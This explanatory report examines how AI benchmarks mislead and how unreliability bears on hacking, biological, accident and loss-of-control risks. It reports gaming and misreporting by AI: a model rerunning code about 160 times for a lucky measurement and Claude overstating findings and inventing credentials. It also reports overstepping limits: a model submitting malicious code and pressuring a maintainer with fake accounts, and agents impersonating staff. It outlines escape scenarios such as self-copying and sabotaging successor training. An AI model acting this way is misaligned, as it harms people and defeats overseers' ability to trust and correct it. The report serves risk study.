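Some tests give a model credit if any of several attempts succeeds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Most count single attempts, but OpenAI scores one set of hacking exercises by pass@12 (success in at least one of 12 attempts) and another by pass@16, and Anthropic scores one of its tests by pass@8. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent run would score 93% on pass@12. The higher figure is useful for judging whether an attacker who keeps trying would eventually get in, but a customer who runs the model once should expect a 20% chance of success.

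Models sometimes do this kind of selection themselves. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about that model, the model once ran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. If measurements vary at random with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 160 will be about 5% above the average, even though the code has not improved.

Product announcements are also selective. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions three working electronic devices that the models designed and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. These are real achievements, but readers can't work out how often the models succeed at such projects without knowing how many others people tried.

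### Tasks that are easy to mark

A benchmark needs a scoring rule, so work that is hard to score tends to get left out. The Remote Labor Index included only freelance projects whose results judges could assess by looking or listening. Epoch AI thinks this requirement is why the collection has so much multimedia work.

Models are better at tasks with clear feedback. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and sent its findings to Anthropic. The model did markedly better than earlier ones in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where a number shows whether each change has helped. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like this one. On two tests that required more judgment, including an open-ended research project, the model was still below expert level. METR suspects that feedback in much real AI research is sparser and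 more expensive than in the usual tests.

Anthropic had run into the same problem in April. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, it concluded, mainly from its staff's daily use of the model, that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers. Anthropic admitted that this was hard to demonstrate to outsiders, because the model did very well on any task defined clearly enough to make a formal test.

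Task selection can also make a test harder than the job. The professionals who wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents, the simulated office benchmark, used AI to make them harder for models. Epoch AI can't tell how unrepresentative this made the tasks.

### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Programming benchmarks are especially prone to it because many use public code, and the real fixes are public too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company found contamination and design faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and told other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its advice.

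By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high for such a faulty benchmark. Engineers had judged 249 tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete work through, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only about 69. The model must therefore have passed at least about 36 tasks with a different main fault, such as missing instructions or tests that reject correct work. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the published solutions.

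Contamination doesn't always change scores much. After publishing its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model had reached three more answers on a web-search benchmark in unintended ways. Marking them wrong lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a second version of the test, Anthropic flagged 11 such answers. When it blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, the model still got eight right.

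The safest precaution is to test a model on something newer than its training data. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game from nearly a decade ago, and then its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a model that had only memorised advice about the old game would probably have done much worse at the new one.

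### Tuned harnesses and tidy inputs

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. Smaller changes to a harness can also raise scores. On a security benchmark that awards up to 16 points for progress towards controlling a program, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 when it worked without interruption and 12.6 when the harness prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. A customer who accepts the work when the model first reports that it has finished will get something closer to the lower result.

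The tested product may differ from the one on sale. Anthropic ran those security tests with its safeguards off. In the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, a filter usually sends security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to do about as well as Opus 4.8 on security work.

Testers also simplify the work. Epoch AI points out that in GDPval's ready-made tasks, the model doesn't have to ask what the client wants or consider a company's policies and strategy. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

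Hacking tests also differ from real conditions. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, but nobody was defending it. A company with good monitoring and a security team might have caught the model partway through.

### Graders that miss defects

SWE-bench Verified counts a piece of code as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study of whether maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, would agree. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

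The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading.

Some of the rejected code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes didn't fix the original problem or broke something else, and the tests missed these failures. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which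 is now more than a year old.

An AI grader can be more misleading, because its error may change from one model to the next. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the people who score the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens the AI's files and the professional's, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned it on four older models by adjusting a single threshold until the judge's overall pass rate matched the 3.3% that people had given. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

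| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.25%) | 43 of 240 (17.9%) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.3%) | 45 of 240 (18.8%) | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. This makes it useful for telling which of two models is better. But its pass rate overstated the share of projects Opus 4.8 could do, putting it at nearly one in five when the true figure was one in twelve.

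The Center's explanation is that judging this work requires skill with professional software, which today's agents lack. For example, GPT-5.5's fake picture of a bathroom looked fine to anyone who didn't open the 3D model. This lack of skill explains why the judge misses defects, but not why it missed more in newer models' work. One likely reason is that the tuning only matched the totals. Older models often produced corrupt or unfinished files, which are easy to reject, while newer ones produce complete files with subtler faults. The newer models had also revised their work until an AI critic approved it, which may have left only defects that an AI can't detect.

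### Why a proof checker makes unreliable work usable

Grading errors do even more damage when someone relies on the grader to pick out the good work. If an AI is right with probability p, and a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction e of the wrong ones, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × e)

| How often the AI is right | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of them | Accepts 10% of them |
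|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

When the checker never makes mistakes, as with the Riemann proof, the AI's failure rate affects only how much searching is needed. But if the checker occasionally accepts a wrong answer and the AI is rarely right, most of the answers that pass will be wrong.

A proof checker also makes most of the other problems in this section harmless. Keeping only the best attempt is fine when people need only one proof. A tuned harness or a hint from a mathematician can't make a false theorem true, and a leaked proof would still be valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, as Lean's maintainers did for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also doesn't show how often Claude would succeed with other conjectures.

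The Center's judge is much further from perfect. It accepted at least 28 (12%) of the 225 GPT-5.5 projects that people had rejected. If a company used it to decide which of the 240 projects to send to clients, the judge would approve 43, and at most 15 of those would be good enough. That is better than sending all 240, but most of the work sent would still be inadequate.

Office work rarely has anything like a proof checker. A mathematician can state a theorem exactly before anyone looks for a proof, but a manager who orders a market report can't list everything that would make it good, and thinks of some requirements only when reading the draft. Checking the report's reasoning takes someone who knows about as much as a competent author and has time to read the sources. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 almost never invents citations but sometimes misstates a real source's findings, and that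 catching these errors takes familiarity with the field. Some decisions, such as whom to hire, can only really be judged by how they turn out, and by then it is too late to try again.

A program can reliably check some parts of office work, such as whether a payroll adds up or a refund went to the right account. Most programming is harder to check than payroll but easier than market reports, since automated tests catch many errors but let through the kind of code that METR's maintainers rejected. A company can get more out of an unreliable model by separating the work that a program can check from the work that needs a person, though the latter often includes the most important decisions.

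### The Firefox test

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 72% of its attempts to exploit security flaws in the web browser Firefox, compared with under 1% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Anthropic's report, the model received examples of 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of Firefox, and had to use them to take control of the program and copy a secret file. Anthropic ran five attempts from each kind of crash, 250 in all. The target was only the part of the browser that runs websites' code, without the isolation and other defences that surround it in the real product. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed all the flaws in the next version.

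Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic then removed those two and repeated the test. Its report gives the results in charts, which *Firefox 147* transcribes:

| Model | Full success, all flaws | Full success, without the two | Full or partial, all flaws | Full or partial, without the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
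| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

The main figures match Anthropic's separate account of 181 full successes and 29 partial ones. Anthropic says it reran the original test for a later report and Mythos Preview scored 70.8%, so the first result was not a fluke.

The 72% mostly measures how consistently the model found and exploited the two most useful flaws, because the 250 attempts were not 250 different problems. This is a worrying skill, since an attacker needs only one flaw that works. But the 72% is not the share of Firefox's flaws that the model can exploit, and certainly not the model's chance of breaking into a browser with its defences in place.

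The 4.4% is just as easy to misread, because some of the remaining crashes may not have been exploitable by anyone, so nobody knows the highest possible score. The model also made at least partial progress about as often as before, but seldom succeeded fully. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two best flaws. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had recognised them as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

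Later tests suggest that 4.4% is too low as a general estimate. Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on 18 other recent Firefox security fixes, and it built working exploits for eight. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that these flaws became public only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. With only 18 cases, the true rate could be from about 22% to 69%.

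By September, a newer model, Mythos 5.1, had reached 98% on the original Firefox test. That score leaves hardly any room to measure further progress and may still depend largely on the same two flaws. A test on 41 flaws in the equivalent part of Google's Chrome, with some standard defences switched on, is more informative. Mythos 5.1 succeeded fully in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%.

### How tests understate ability

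A genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but a failure may only show that the test was badly set up. When the Center for AI Safety first tested agents on freelance projects, it gave them one hour for work that had taken people 29 hours on average, on computers with little of the relevant software. Epoch AI suspected that this held the models back. The Center then installed more software and extended the time limit considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the poor set-up was not the main reason for the low scores at that stage.

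Epoch AI has similar doubts about APEX-Agents, which gives the model 79 special tools, many of them unfamiliar versions of common programming tools that the model could probably have used directly. Small budgets also lower scores. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic also cut short some of that model's AI research tests for lack of time, and describes the scores as lower bounds.

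Faulty questions can cap every model's score. ExploitGym is a security benchmark with nearly 900 real flaws, and its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the full attack that the test requires. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 50% has solved about 77% of the problems that can be solved. A cap also hides differences between the best models, because they all score close to it. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why many people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 until newer, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits.

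Another reason was that some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was about level with GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Readers often can't spot such problems from the published score. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced its latest reviews of other organisations' benchmarks. It had verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four more.

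## Which risks need reliable AI and which do not

The best of many attempts gives an office manager a misleading idea of a model, but it may describe quite accurately what an attacker can get out of it. Someone trying to break into a computer system can run a model a hundred times and use the one result that works, but someone who wants an agent to run a payroll can't discard its failures in this way. How far an AI system's failures reduce the danger from it therefore depends on the harm, particularly on the resources each attempt takes, whether anyone can check that it succeeded, and the consequences if it fails.

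| Risk | One attempt | Checking success | Price of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Minutes or hours of computing | Usually quick, often automatic | Small in private, larger on a network that someone is watching |
| Biological weapons | Weeks of laboratory work | Slow, and needs equipment and skill | Lost time and materials, possible injury or discovery |
| Accidents | Any ordinary action | Often nobody checks | The failure is the harm |
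| Loss of control | A long series of actions | Varies from step to step | Discovery, and perhaps shutdown |

The price of a failure can matter more than how often failures happen. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p on each attempt and can tell when an attempt has worked. After each failure there is a chance d that something puts an end to the attempts, such as an arrest. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, and each attempt is independent of the others:

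chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Success rate per attempt | No failure ends the attempts | 1% of failures do | 10% do | 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 90% | 100% | almost 100% | 99% | 95% |

An attacker who can nearly always retry after a failure gains little by switching from a model that works 10% of the time to one that works 90% of the time. But if half of all failures prevent further attempts, the same switch raises the chance of eventual success from 18% to 95%. AI's unreliability therefore protects people mainly against harms that an attacker has few chances to cause.

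### Hacking

In the Firefox test, Claude Mythos Preview fully succeeded in only 4.4% of its attempts once Anthropic had removed the two most useful flaws. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 99% (1 − 0.956^100). A 4.4% success rate would be unacceptable in accounting, but an attacker can practise on a private copy of a program, where nobody sees the failures, and use a computer to check whether an attack worked.

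The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent, because failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests. The SRE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts, each with a 55.9% chance of success, would have solved 96%.

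When a model repeatedly fails on the same security flaws, this protects a specific target more than it protects potential victims as a group. If the model can always exploit 4.4% of flaws and never the rest, a spy who needs to exploit one specific flaw has a 4.4% chance of success, however long the model runs. A criminal who will accept any victim can try another flaw after each failure, and has a 99% chance of at least one success after trying 100 flaws.

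An espionage campaign in 2025 suggests how attackers cope with an unreliable model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

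When attackers used Claude, it made the same kinds of mistakes as in office work. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

But the checking took little time. In one example from Anthropic's account, one to four hours of Claude's work needed two to ten minutes of a person's time. An invented password is also easier to catch than an invented court case, because it fails as soon as someone tries it. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one in six of its targets. A spy agency might be very satisfied with that success rate, even though it would be a poor score on an office test.

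The report is weaker evidence of how much difference Claude made. The group was well funded and used mostly common, freely available hacking tools, so it might have broken into some of the same organisations anyway. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service. But it was able to intervene, and it banned the group's accounts and notified the affected organisations. In the formula's terms, a company that runs the model for its users can raise d.

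Nobody can do this for an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai had specifically trained its model GLM 5.3 to find security flaws and was limiting access to selected security partners. By November, Epoch AI described the model as widely available. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's offline test, GLM 5.3 compromised six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The developers had already fixed the flaws it used, but the fixes had not yet reached users. Epoch couldn't get the same result with Chrome, though it thinks a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

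The cost per success matters more to an attacker than the success rate. If an attempt costs $20 and one in 50 succeeds, each success costs $1,000 on average, the same as if every attempt cost $1,000 and worked. Prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling quickly, so a model with a low success rate can become affordable without becoming more reliable.

In mid-2026 the UK's AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. If the best closed models can't yet carry out a particular kind of attack, that is reassuring only until they learn to. Attackers who need open weights would then have to wait about another half a year.

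So far, this has not caused a visible surge in harm to ordinary people. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares polls from June and September 2026 by Epoch AI and Ipsos. The share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase after the release of Claude Fable 5. The polls covered individuals, so they would miss most attacks on companies and governments. They would also miss a small rise. For example, two polls of 1,000 people each couldn't distinguish a rate of 10% from 11%.

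A count of published reports points the other way. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The data include only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, and only 57 of the 289 attacks since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Reporters and security firms now look for signs of AI, which would raise the numbers even if attackers had changed nothing. This closer attention is a weaker explanation for the last column, where the share of attacks in which AI did some of the work itself rose from 16% to 45% in a year.

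Defenders also benefit when attempts take little effort and their results can be checked. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious security flaws in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. Some of those flaws would otherwise have been available to attackers, which may be one reason the polls are flat. But attackers can also learn from each disclosure where to look until users install the fix, and the attacks that GLM 5.3 built in Epoch's test depended on that delay.

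The flat polls are evidence about how much damage criminals have done with AI so far. They don't show that the models are incapable of more, just as low adoption by companies doesn't show that models can't do office work. Like companies, criminals have to learn new tools, and many make a living from fraud that never required exploiting a browser flaw.

### Biological weapons

An attacker gets far fewer attempts in laboratory work than in attacking software. A computer can quickly make 100 attempts to attack a program, whereas a person might manage six attempts at a difficult biological procedure in a year. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99% in 100 attempts but only 26% in six. When a laboratory attempt fails, the cause could be faulty instructions, a contaminated sample or poor technique, and a beginner may not be able to tell which.

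By early 2025, AI models had become very good at answering written questions on this subject. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The largest test of whether such knowledge helps a beginner in a real laboratory took place that summer. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

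Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and how to use AI, and they chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

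| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was whether participants completed the three core tasks. It probably helped with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the individual steps of the tasks. In a statistical model that pools the results, the estimated success rate for a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

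The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help beginners, though many people read it that way. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists had also overestimated how many people would succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The forecasts reported with the trial were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

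A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, all of which the trial left out. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more training in using AI, or a better model. Active Site cautions against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that AI could do.

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and can't easily write down. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, suggests that bad advice was also to blame. It examined the AI group's attempts to assemble pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main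 obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested the right pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their final attempt with a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked.

Counting only people who picked the right pieces, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on part, rather than 12 of 56 (21%). The higher figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because those who picked the right pieces were probably also more careful in the hands-on work. But choosing the pieces is work for a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. These models also handle badly worded questions better. Some of the protection in 2025 therefore came from model errors that developers have since corrected.

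Researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience still offers against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that it is a poor defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that models could guide motivated users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed. It cites a study in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet, a much larger benefit than anyone has measured in a laboratory.

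The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A model that is wrong a third of the time is dangerous to follow blindly but may be very useful to someone who can spot the errors. The trial of beginners therefore provides little evidence about the people who would start with the best chance of success.

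No one has published a comparable laboratory trial of late-2026 models. The newest human study is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. This small study compared how well beginners could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Reflection's new model, Beam, and with an existing model, Kimi K3. The participants did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. The study is also narrower than Active Site's because it measures how much Beam would help beyond a model people can already use, rather than how much AI helps beyond the internet. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

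### Accidents

In hacking and biology, an AI system's mistakes get in the way of the person trying to do harm. In an accident, the mistake is what does the harm, so evidence that models fail at ordinary work is a reason for more concern:

expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × average severity

If agents take a million actions a day and one in 10,000 fails, there are 100 failures a day. If one failure in 1,000 is serious, such as the deletion of a customer database, a serious failure happens about every ten days. Raising reliability from 99.99% to 99.999% would still leave ten failures a day and a serious one about every 100 days.

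Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 million and 170 million agents at once on the best models, though there may not be demand for so many (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October issue). If 30 million agents each took 100 actions a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce 300,000 failures a day.

Rabanser and colleagues, who ran the Princeton reliability study, argued to the US government that regulators should treat unreliable behaviour as a security problem even when there is no attacker and the model has no hidden aims (Princeton University, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). An airline's agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two is not enforcing the airline's policy, whatever that policy is. They also pointed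 out that agents increasingly use one another's output, so one agent's error can become another's starting assumption.

An agent's output can take effect immediately (automation) or only after a person approves it (augmentation). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time could be a good assistant but would be unacceptable working alone in a role where errors matter. The same model can therefore be harmless in one company and dangerous in another.

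Better models won't necessarily cause fewer accidents, because people give more work to a system they trust. If the failure rate falls to a tenth but companies let agents take 100 times as many unsupervised actions, there will be ten times as many failures. Very unreliable agents do limited damage because few people use them unsupervised, and near-perfect ones do little because they rarely fail. The worst period may be in between, when agents are good enough that people have stopped checking them.

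Copies of one model also fail together. If 1,000 human clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new form, about ten will misread it. If 1,000 companies use the same model, there may be a 1% chance that all of them misread it on the same day. The average number of errors is the same, but 1,000 errors at once are much harder to recover from than ten.

### Loss of control

Many of the most serious warnings about AI concern loss of control, in which people can't stop a system from pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. In the best-known version, the system hides what it is doing while it gathers money, computing power or influence.

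Everyday unreliability looks like good evidence against the risk of an AI carrying out a long deception. A model that sends the police a false tip or tells a shop's customers that it is wearing a blazer doesn't seem ready for a plan that would take many steps over weeks or years while people tried to catch it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is only 37%.

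The calculation assumes that any mistake reveals the plan. If people notice only one error in ten, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps unnoticed, the same as an agent with a 0.1% error rate when people notice every error. The quality of human supervision therefore matters as much as the agent's reliability. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to discover the false police tip.

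Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related idea. They note that the usual scenario requires a system to have the wrong goal and also to pursue it consistently for a long time. They measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high has only bias, so its incoherence is 0. A scale that is right on average but reads 3 kg too high half the time and 3 kg too low the other half has only variance, so its incoherence is 1. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be like the scale that always reads too high.

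The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones still had a larger random share of errors, although they were about equally accurate.

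Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but possibly less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that works step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

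Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would shift some concern from loss of control to accidents, without necessarily reducing the total amount of concern. They also think it makes it more important to study the consistent error that arises when developers train a model on a badly chosen objective. Their own tasks had clear right answers, but where the objective is badly chosen, they expect this error to dominate as models improve.

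The random share of a model's error can rise without making the model less able to carry out a plan, because success on a long plan depends on the amount of random error, not its share of the total. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, half bias and half variance, and a large one has an error of 20, with 5 from bias and 15 from variance. Incoherence, the random share, is 50% for the small model and 75% for the large one, but the amount of random error falls from 50 to 15. The models in the study are also from 2025, and METR's time horizons show that newer ones can carry out far longer software tasks.

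An agent with a fixed goal can still produce random outcomes. A weak chess player always tries to win but loses in a different way every time. The experiments measured how far answers strayed from what the researchers wanted, so they can't establish whether a model that failed had a different goal. They are better evidence about how models fail at assigned tasks than about what a model with its own goals would do.

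People who worry about loss of control have other replies to the argument from unreliability. The simplest is that AI would have many chances to get out of control. If 30 million agents were running and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per day of doing so, it would happen about 11 times a year. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, though, and nobody knows whether the true number is higher, lower or zero. Copies of a model also tend to fail in the same situations, so a million copies may amount to far fewer than a million independent attempts.

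Discovering an AI's misbehavior also doesn't necessarily end the danger. In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October, agents in another outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. People caught both incidents, which were not attempts to escape human control, and companies kept using and releasing capable models. If d in the formula at the start of this section is the chance that a failure ends all further attempts, it has so far been low.

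A plan might also do lasting damage without fully succeeding. An agent that copied itself to a computer nobody monitors, or planted a flaw in the code used to train its successor, would change the conditions for the next attempt even if people stopped everything else it was doing. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then less informative than the chance of completing the first 20 that can't be undone. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 20 steps without an error 82% of the time.

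The strongest reply seems to be that unreliability is temporary. The length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time is doubling about every four months. At that rate, under Ord's rough model, an agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about two years after it reached 50%. The model is uncertain at such high reliability, and planning in secret differs from writing software. Even so, in 2026 the argument from unreliability is a reason to expect loss of control later, not to rule it out.

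### Why safety frameworks test the best case

The largest AI developers have written safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections a model needs once it has them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its production safeguards switched off and announced that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The announcement gives each model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort.

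These conditions make sense in a test for danger, though they would be misleading in an advertisement for office software. Attackers can choose the most favourable settings, repeat failed attempts and look for ways around the safeguards. Anyone who stole the model could remove the safeguards altogether. Users also find better ways to work with a model after its release, so a developer that tests it with little effort could underestimate what the same model will do six months later.

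A test meant to measure a model's best performance can still overstate it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the older flaws in training, so it built a version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, about seven times the 5.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 39% is probably a better guide to how Astra would do with a new flaw.

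A safeguard has to work every time, because a dangerous ability matters even if it works only once. If a filter blocks 99.9% of harmful requests and each attempt to get past it is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A developer therefore has to report the model's best performance and the safeguard's worst, since an average is of little use for either.

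Much of this evidence now depends on AI graders, because people can't read millions of transcripts. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and a grader catches 90% of those runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it will catch 90 of the 100 bad ones, miss the other ten, and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the flagged runs will be bad, so people will have to check about 10,000 transcripts to find the 90.

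False alarms mostly waste time. Missed cases do more damage to the evidence, especially if the grader misses more of them as models improve. If a new model's misbehaviour is subtler and the grader catches only 45% of it, the developer will find 45 bad runs instead of 90 and may report that misbehaviour has halved, although it is as common as before. The automated judge for freelance projects was similarly less accurate on newer models than on older ones.

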